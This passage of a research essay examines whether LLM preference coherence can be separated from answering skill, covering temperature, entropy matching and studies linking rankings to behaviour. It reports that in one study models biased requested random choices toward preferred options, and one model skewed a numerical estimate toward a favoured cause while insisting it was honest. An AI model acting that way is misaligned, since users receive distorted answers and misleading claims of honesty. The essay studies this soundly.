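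One remedy is to average the log-odds instead of the probabilities. The average here is 1, which stays positive when divided by any temperature. But x then wins because one wording strongly favours it, although the other two favour the other option. Running the whole analysis separately for each wording avoids having to choose how to average.

### Models that hide their log-odds

The procedure works on some closed models. Wasson and colleagues obtained the probabilities of the most likely first tokens from GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. In each model, the two answer labels together had at least 98.9% of the probability on average. Mattei and Loureiro show that log-probabilities give the same result as the original logits, so a researcher can apply any temperature to these probabilities afterwards. Wasson and colleagues had to exclude Claude because it doesn't provide them.

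If a model reasons before it answers, temperature affects the reasoning as well as the final letter. Mattei and Loureiro give a two-token example in which one choice of first token makes the second token almost certain and the other leaves it nearly random. If the choice that leaves it nearly random is slightly more likely, lowering the temperature makes the model choose it more often, and the output as a whole becomes more random over part of the temperature range. The search in step 3 could then find several matching temperatures or none.

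Temperature may also be impossible to set or have little effect. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* notes that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it ran as reasoning models, offer no temperature control. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) compared the variety of word associations from people and models. At temperature 2, a Mistral model scored 33.8 and a Llama model 27.5, compared with 38.4 for people, but a larger Qwen model scored only 2.6. *D-Models and E-Models* (2026) describes a group of models whose token probabilities stay sharply concentrated at higher temperatures.

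Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, varied temperature to change how closely GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed expected utility on two tasks, insurance claims and gambles on urns. If temperature simply divided the log-odds, this sensitivity should have fallen as temperature rose in all four combinations of model and task, but Helzner detected a clear effect in only two.

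When temperature isn't available, a researcher can add noise by reversing some of the recorded answers at random. If each answer flips with probability $f$, a choice probability of $p$ becomes

$$p'=(1-f)p+f(1-p).$$

This weakens strong and weak preferences almost alike. To raise the sharp model in the earlier example to 0.74 bits, about 18.7% of its answers have to flip:

| | a over b, b over c | a over c | Cycle rate |
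|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 95.3% | 99.8% | 0.45% |
| Temperature 3 | 73.1% | 88.1% | 12.7% |
| Flipping 18.7% of answers | 78.3% | 81.1% | 15.4% |

After the flips, the sharp model looks less coherent than the noisy one, although their rankings are identical. Temperature keeps the wide gap between a and c easier to judge than the other two gaps, but random flips mostly erase that advantage. A study that flipped answers for closed models and used temperature for open ones would therefore be biased against the closed models. Flipping answers for every model wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the sharpest models would need the most flips.

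Researchers can also estimate the log-odds from repeated answers, but this takes many samples. At log-odds of 6, the model gives its less likely answer about once in 400 tries. Twenty samples will usually split 20–0, but they often would at log-odds of 4 too, so the researcher can't tell the two apart.

### Controlling away the strength of preferences

Entropy matching treats all differences in how decisively models choose as noise, but some may reflect differences in preference strength. A model with a stronger preference for a saved life over a coffee mug should choose the life more reliably. Mazeika and colleagues interpret greater decisiveness in larger models as emerging completeness, meaning that the models come to have a preference between any two outcomes. Choices alone can't separate stronger preferences from lower noise, so entropy matching removes both.

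If a difference between the models remains after matching, and the spacing of the options can't explain it, that would be good evidence that one model's ranking is more orderly. If matching removes the difference, that would show that the rankings are about equally orderly, but not whether the stronger model had also come to hold its preferences more firmly.

Combining the two controls could reduce this ambiguity. A researcher could find the temperature at which each model reaches the same entropy on the placebo questions, then use that temperature for the value questions. If the sharp model's log-odds were also three times as large on placebos, its temperature would be 3 and the difference in value cycles would disappear. If the two models were equally sharp on placebos, both would stay at temperature 1, and the gap between 12.7% and 0.45% would remain and be specific to the value questions.

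This depends on a well-matched placebo. A large model may answer questions about cities more sharply because it knows their populations, and dividing its value log-odds by the same factor would then overcorrect. Stating all the necessary facts in the placebo prompts would reduce the problem, though larger models may still be better at applying a rule. The combined control also can't identify the source of the extra sharpness on value questions, which may come from preference tuning that trained the model to answer them firmly.

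## Whether coherence can be separated from competence at answering

Placebo comparisons and entropy matching are both ways to subtract the effect of reliable answering before judging coherence. Whether this makes sense depends on what it takes to have preferences. Some researchers and philosophers would count understanding and low noise as part of having coherent preferences. Others would reply that even perfectly orderly answers don't show that a model values anything.

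A short program illustrates the disagreement. It takes two numbers, labelled A and B, and returns the label of the larger one. Like a model that always picks the longer text, it would get perfect scores for confidence, cycles and utility fit, with each number serving as its own utility. If a fault makes the program return the wrong label one time in ten, its single answers form cycles in 9% of triples, and repairing the fault reduces the rate to zero. Did the program have preferences to begin with, and if so, did the repair make them more coherent?

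### Utilities as a description of choices

Mazeika and colleagues use "utilities" in a technical sense, to mean "a coordinate system for whatever values an agent happens to hold". They explain goodness of fit as, roughly, how well a model's noisy comparisons can sort the outcomes, so a sorting program is close to an ideal case of good fit.

On this view, the repair did make the program's answers more coherent, and how it did so doesn't matter. The same is true of a language model that learns what a carbon tax is or starts to answer less randomly. Comprehension and low noise are then causes of coherence, so calling them rival explanations would be a mistake.

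That is a consistent way to use the word, and it protects the trend with model size from most objections about noise and comprehension. But the trend is then evidence only about choices. Mazeika and colleagues also conclude that utility maximisation shapes AI outputs and that AIs are acquiring goals and values of their own. Nobody would conclude from the sorting program's perfect score that it has goals and values of its own, so the stronger claim about AIs needs other evidence.

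Their results on gambles don't settle whether coherence can be separated from competence, because a program could show the same kind of coherence just by doing arithmetic. The basic program can't evaluate a gamble with a 50% chance of 100 and a 50% chance of 0. With a few more lines of code, it could multiply each number by its probability and add the results. It would then value the gamble at 50, with an expected utility error of zero, and so show one of the hallmarks of an expected utility maximiser.

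Mazeika and colleagues also note that utilities can express an absolute rule, such as a ban on torture whatever the benefits, only with infinite values. They take this to suggest that utilities are necessary but not sufficient for a complete account of value.

### Understanding as a precondition

The philosopher Donald Davidson held that an interpreter has to work out a person's beliefs, desires and what their words mean together, and can do this only by assuming that the person is mostly rational and mostly right about the world. Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict what it will do by treating it as a rational agent.

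If they are right, a model that can't follow a question about carbon taxes has no preferences about carbon taxes, rather than muddled ones. Controlling for comprehension would then remove something that preferences require, and a fall in cycle rates as small models begin to understand the options would mark the point where preferences appear. The claim that values emerge with scale would then make fairly good sense.

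However, the argument covers only the part of the trend where comprehension is in doubt. The open-weight models that Buchanan and Foster tested all understood the portfolio questions, yet a percentage point of return shifted one model's logits 38 times as much as another's. A difference like that would change the cycle rate of single answers even among models that all meet the precondition.

Davidson and Dennett also require more than orderly answers to one type of question. Dennett often used the example of a chess computer, whose opponent does better by assuming that it wants to win than by trying to trace its code. Assuming that the sorting program wants large numbers adds nothing, because "it returns the larger number" already predicts everything it does. Language models have preferences in Dennett's sense if attributing preferences to them predicts behaviour that "it answers the question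 in the prompt" does not.

### Errors as slips

L. Jonathan Cohen argued in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981) that mistakes in reasoning experiments don't show that people lack a rational competence. For Cohen, the standards of good reasoning come from ordinary people's considered intuitions, so people's underlying competence can't fall short of those standards. Their mistakes must come from performance factors, such as limited memory or a misleading question.

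One should therefore remove the noise from a model's answers before judging its coherence. The faulty sorting program, for example, contained the right order even before it was repaired, and the majority of 20 answers on each pair would have recovered it. The repair improved the program's performance without changing that order.

Davidson found something similar in people, in an experiment he recalled in *Hempel on Explaining Action* (1976). Participants chose between the same options over several sessions, without feedback, and their choices became steadily more consistent. If we take the option a person chose most often from each pair as the one they preferred, their preferences contained hardly any cycles. Davidson took this to mean that the participants had consistent values from the start and got better at expressing them.

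Cohen's argument for people doesn't carry over to language models, because nobody derives the standards of rational choice from a model's intuitions. Whether a model has an orderly competence is an open question that needs evidence. If researchers simply assumed that it did, they could dismiss every inconsistency as a slip, and every model would count as coherent. Slips should become rarer with repeated samples, clearer wording or more time to think, but the book of fixed but arbitrary answers repeats the same cycles however often one asks.

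Even when averaging removes the noise, the remaining pattern in the answers may reflect only a skill. Removing the noise from the faulty program's answers shows that it can sort numbers, which is very different from caring about large ones.

### Order without values

Wasson and colleagues hold that a model can't be weighing moral values against each other if no ranking fits its choices. They add that a model whose choices do fit a ranking may have produced them by a process "devoid of moral content". They use "moral performance" for producing appropriate answers and "moral competence" for producing them in response to morally relevant considerations. (Competence in this sense is much more demanding than skill at answering.)

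The sorting program is such a process. Its order is perfect, but it has no values, and repairing the fault brings it no closer to having any. On this view, comprehension and low noise can explain why a model passes a necessary test, but passing doesn't establish what produced the order.

An analyst who may redescribe the options after seeing the choices can also fit a utility function to circular choices. Suppose a model chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a. The analyst can treat "a when the alternative was b" and "a when the alternative was c" as different outcomes, do the same for b and c, and give every chosen outcome a utility of 1 and every rejected one a 0. These six utilities match all three choices but don't predict any other choice. Mazeika and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing their outcomes in advance and predicting held-out pairs. Their utilities do contain information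 about how a model will choose, but the sorting program's utilities would contain the same kind of information about its choices.

An order may not even be necessary, since a person with no settled ranking of loyalty and honesty may care a great deal about both. Wasson and colleagues' narrower claim, about weighing options as more or less wrong, is easier to defend.

### Is a collapsed model more coherent?

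Suppose preference tuning makes a model choose the higher-ranked option in each pair 99% of the time instead of 70%. The cycle rate of single answers falls from 21% to 1%, but the more likely answer to each question stays the same.

If a utility function only describes choices, whether the model has become more coherent depends on which choices the function describes. The model's single answers have become more coherent, but its usual answers have the same order as before. Mazeika and colleagues interpret greater decisiveness as emerging completeness, so by that measure the model's preferences have become more complete. Under Cohen's distinction between competence and performance, the model is no more competent than before, because only its performance has changed.

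Cohen's distinction seems the better guide here. A user could undo the whole improvement by raising the temperature, and it would be strange to say that a sampling setting changes how coherent a model's values are. The case would be different if tuning had also replaced circular preferences with a ranking, because no temperature setting could reverse that.

A model that has collapsed into always answering "A" gives an interpreter less evidence of preferences than a noisy model whose answers depend on the options. By Dennett's test, the collapsed model would be further from having preferences, even though its output entropy is zero.

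### Rankings that depend on the question

Unlike the sorting program, a language model can sort by almost any rule that a prompt names. For example, in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five frontier models to compare 72 possible donation recipients in pairs by their positive impact on the world. The models also ranked 36 of the recipients in a single list. For every model, this ranking correlated at 0.91 to 0.92 with the one from the pairwise comparisons.

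As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with alphabetical order. The correlations between the pairwise and direct alphabetical rankings were at least 0.999. By this measure, the models' alphabetical rankings were more coherent than their rankings by impact.

Slama and colleagues use the control to show that the models can follow ranking instructions and that their impact rankings aren't simply alphabetical (the two orders correlated at only 0.06 to 0.09). But the control also shows that a model can produce a nearly perfect order merely because it was asked to. If a ranking reflects values, it should also affect what the model does when it isn't asked to rank anything.

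The free-text test by Mazeika and colleagues only partly separates coherence from competence at answering. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time, so the ranking is not an artefact of the letters A and B. But the models were still answering a question about which option they favour, and a program that prints the largest number on a list would score 100% on such a test.

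Answer noise affects this score too. Suppose a question has five possible answers whose utilities are one logit apart. A model that samples its answer will pick the top one 64% of the time. If the gaps are half as wide, that falls to 43%, although the ranking is the same. So the rise with capability could again come from less random answers.

Changing a model's utilities would be a stronger test, because behaviour that depends on them should change too. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to reproduce the votes of their simulated citizen assembly. The model's free-text answers named its highest-utility option 36.6% of the time before training and 30.0% of the time afterwards, measured against its new utilities. They take this to mean that the model still uses its utilities. The 30.0% is weaker evidence for that the more often training left the top option unchanged, because in those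 cases the model could have kept giving its earlier answer.

### Donation advice, refusals and test scores

Slama and colleagues studied behaviour in separate conversations, without telling the models to act on a preference. In some, a simulated user asked for advice about a donation. In others, the user needed help with a task and promised to donate the prize money to a named recipient. The tasks were yes-or-no questions about short passages (BoolQ), problems that require tools such as web search (GAIA) and computer security challenges (Cybench).

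| Behaviour | Relation to the model's ranking |
|---|---|
| Advice on which of two recipients to choose | Correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 in all five models |
| Advice on how to divide $100,000 | Correlation of 0.80 to 0.91 in all five |
| Refusals to give donation advice | More for lower-ranked recipients in all five (0.57 to 0.83) |
| Accuracy on BoolQ | Higher for preferred recipients in two models, lower in one, no clear relation in two |
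| Refusals on BoolQ | More for lower-ranked recipients in one model, fewer in one, no clear relation in one; two never refused |
| Success on GAIA and Cybench | No detectable relation in any model |

The advice results are the strongest, but they show the least about values. The preference question was about positive impact on the world, and the later question was about which recipient the user should donate to. A model that had an opinion about impact but didn't care about it would still give matching advice.

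Refusals are harder to explain as skill at answering, because the user wanted an answer. But the ranking may not have caused them. If training made the models wary of controversial organisations, it could both lower those organisations' rank and make refusals more likely. The stated reasons also changed with rank. In three models, 51% to 61% of refusals for the least preferred recipients were explained by the choice being a personal decision, compared with 96% to 99% for the most preferred.

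The clearest positive result on BoolQ was that accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. An effect this small would have been undetectable on the harder tasks. For each model, Slama and colleagues compared 1,325 GAIA runs for preferred recipients with 1,325 for others. If about half the runs succeeded, the margin of error on the difference would be roughly four percentage points, even with independent runs. On Cybench, with 400 runs on each side, it would be about seven points.

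Correlating the alphabetical rankings with BoolQ accuracy could serve as a placebo test, showing how large a relation appears when an order can't plausibly matter. Slama and colleagues think their results probably reflect associations learned in training rather than the pursuit of goals. This interpretation fits Wasson and colleagues' caution better than the claim that utilities drive behaviour.

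### When the preferred outcome is the prize

Zhou and Ackerman tested effort more directly with a writing competition in which a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's work won. Work on behalf of high-ranked outcomes won 51.2% of the time, which is close to chance (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage.

Several checks rule out simple explanations. Wider utility gaps didn't produce more wins, as they should have if the preferred outcomes just weren't attractive enough. A promise to save 1,000 people didn't lead to better work than a competition with nothing at stake, and letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference. A direct appeal for effort improved quality in 25 of the 28 combinations, and even calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" raised the win rate to 61.2%, so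 the judges could detect better work.

The same contrast appears in the length of the texts. The appeal for effort made incident reports about 66 words longer, while a preferred outcome added fewer than two.

This result is a problem for the claim that fitted utilities are goals. The models had an orderly ranking and could work harder, but the ranking didn't lead them to do so. The result is consistent with the view that utilities only describe choices, since that view doesn't imply any effect on effort. It also supports the view that a ranking can exist without motivating anything.

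The choice of outcomes may have made an effect hard to find. In three of the four domains, the high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes both involved saving lives. A model could rank 1,000 people above a few animals and still have reason to do its best for either. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, an informal account of an experiment with the same competition set-up, describes most of the preferences as sensible and similar across models, such as saving more lives over fewer and elephants over cockroaches. Models did produce worse work for harmful causes, but that comparison didn't rely on each model's own ranking.

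The link could also be weaker because the preferences measured are not closely related to the behaviour tested. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* notes that studies testing whether models' self-reports predict their behaviour have relied on broad personality traits, which predict specific actions weakly even in people. It proposes instead asking models whether they intend to perform a particular action. By that standard, a model's ranking of lives and policies is a rather indirect predictor of how well it will translate a Chinese text.

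### Preferences that appear uninvited

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) report a closer link between preferences and behaviour. They asked models how much they liked various human leisure activities. In a separate context, a user who couldn't decide asked the model to choose randomly between two of these activities. GPT models, Gemini and some Claude models tended to choose the activity they had rated more highly. They remained biased even when they had a clock tool they could have used to choose randomly.

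The user wanted a random choice, so greater skill at answering would have moved the results closer to 50-50, which is the opposite of what happened. In the sorting program, by comparison, nobody would expect the code for finding the larger of two numbers to bias a separate random-number generator towards large numbers.

Familiarity could still explain some of the correlation, since a model might rate a common activity highly and also name it more often when asked to pick one at random. But Betley and colleagues found that the preferences followed general themes, such as avoiding activities that were morally controversial or could harm the user, which familiarity alone wouldn't obviously produce.

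In another task, the user wanted an accurate estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes and mentioned a bet. The bet would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Most models' estimates shifted towards the side that helped the good cause. In one case, the good cause would get the money only if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 began with 54 million, kept revising its assumptions while insisting that it was being honest, and ended at 36 million.

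For most of their tasks, including this one, Betley and colleagues infer the values from the biased behaviour itself. These tasks show that something like a value affects answers, but they can't show that a separately measured ranking predicts the bias. The leisure activities test whether it does. In an exploratory experiment, models also put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

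These results seem to conflict with those of Zhou and Ackerman, but the tasks differ in two ways. In the giraffe task, the model only has to change a number to secure the good outcome, whereas in the competition it has to write something better and may still lose. The giraffe task also sets a good cause against a bad one, so it is closer to Zhou and Ackerman's use of harmful causes than to their choice between two good outcomes. Models may act on a broad distinction between good and bad without acting on the fine ranking that a utility model recovers.

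Dennett's test supports attributing at least some preferences to these models, because doing so predicts behaviour that the user's instructions don't. But that doesn't tell us whether models with fewer preference cycles in forced choices show more of this bias.

### Beliefs and costs in medical decisions

We can infer a preference from a choice only if we also know what the chooser believes. Suppose a model is asked whether a patient has a disease and answers yes. If it assigns the disease a probability of 30%, it must treat a missed disease as at least 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. If it assigns a probability of 60%, it could treat a missed disease as the less serious mistake. This difficulty led Davidson to insist on interpreting beliefs and desires together.

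Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, dealt with it by asking for the probability separately. Their four models could diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer the decision. If $p$ is the model's probability of disease, the expected costs are

$$(1-p)\,c_{FP},\qquad p\,c_{FN},\qquad c_{D},$$

where $c_{FP}$ is the cost of a false positive, $c_{FN}$ the cost of a false negative and $c_D$ the cost of deferring. With costs of 1, 4 and 0.3, for example, a rational agent diagnoses the disease above a probability of 70%, rules it out below 7.5% and defers in between.

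The researchers fitted these costs to each model's decisions and also asked the model what costs it was using. The table shows how often the model's decision had the lowest expected cost.

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs, with the model's own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
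| Llama-4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The models' choices were therefore more orderly than the models' descriptions of those choices. But the researchers chose the fitted costs to match those same decisions, which gives the fitted costs an advantage. Yamin and colleagues also note that some models almost always deferred in some settings. If a model defers in 80% of cases, a cost function that assigns almost no cost to deferral will match at least 80% of its decisions, whatever the model believes about the patients. Repetitive answers can look coherent for this reason too.

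When the prompt states the probability, the model no longer has to estimate it while deciding, and nearly all the inconsistency disappears in two of the four models (last column). This would support Cohen if the models' preferences had stayed the same, but stating the probability seems to have changed them too. In the fits, the models acted as if deferring had become worse relative to a wrong diagnosis. The 100% for GPT-5 therefore describes a different policy from the one it followed without the stated probability.

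Yamin and colleagues also used the fitted costs to predict how much a correct probability would improve the model's decisions, assuming that its preferences stayed the same. The predictions correlated with the actual improvements at −0.26. When they instead told the model which costs to use, the predictions correlated with the results at 0.56. Separating beliefs from preferences is therefore useful for predicting some changes, but a researcher can't assume that a model's preferences will stay the same when it is given better beliefs.

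### Estimating errors and preferences together

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates errors along with preferences instead of removing the errors first. It models an agent as having a utility function that covers the agent's own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. The model also has parameters for several kinds of imperfect choice, including short-sighted planning, repeating the previous action and occasional random lapses.

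Suppose an agent can take 4 units from a shared resource now and 6 later, or 6 now and 2 later. An agent that wants the largest total and plans ahead takes 4 now and ends up with 10, while a short-sighted agent with the same preferences takes 6 now and ends up with 8. A researcher who assumed perfect planning would conclude that the second agent cared less about the total or wanted the resource to run down.

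Abels and colleagues tested language models in three games in which private gain can conflict with shared interests. Behavioural models that allowed for imperfect choice predicted held-out decisions better than those that assumed optimal planning. Behavioural models fitted to one game also helped predict choices in the others. Preferences estimated from 15 standard tests of attitudes such as altruism and inequality aversion did not consistently predict choices in the games.

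This is some of the best support for treating errors and preferences as separate, because the fitted preferences were useful in situations they had not been fitted to. It is also evidence against relying on simple choice tests, even well-established ones. However, the language models played 24 assigned personas with different priorities, so part of what carried over between games may have been skill at staying in character, which doesn't require sharing the character's values.

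A study connecting behaviour with coherence would need models whose choices differ in coherence. Zhou and Ackerman's seven models had average utility model accuracies between 93.4% and 95.6%, and the two rankings in Slama and colleagues' study agreed almost equally well for all five models. With so little variation, neither study could show whether more coherent models act on their preferences more. Slama and colleagues suggest testing whether preference-driven action grows with scale, and note that larger models might become more coherent without acting any differently. Such a study should also compare models of similar ability whose cycle rates differ after entropy matching, to separate coherence from capability.
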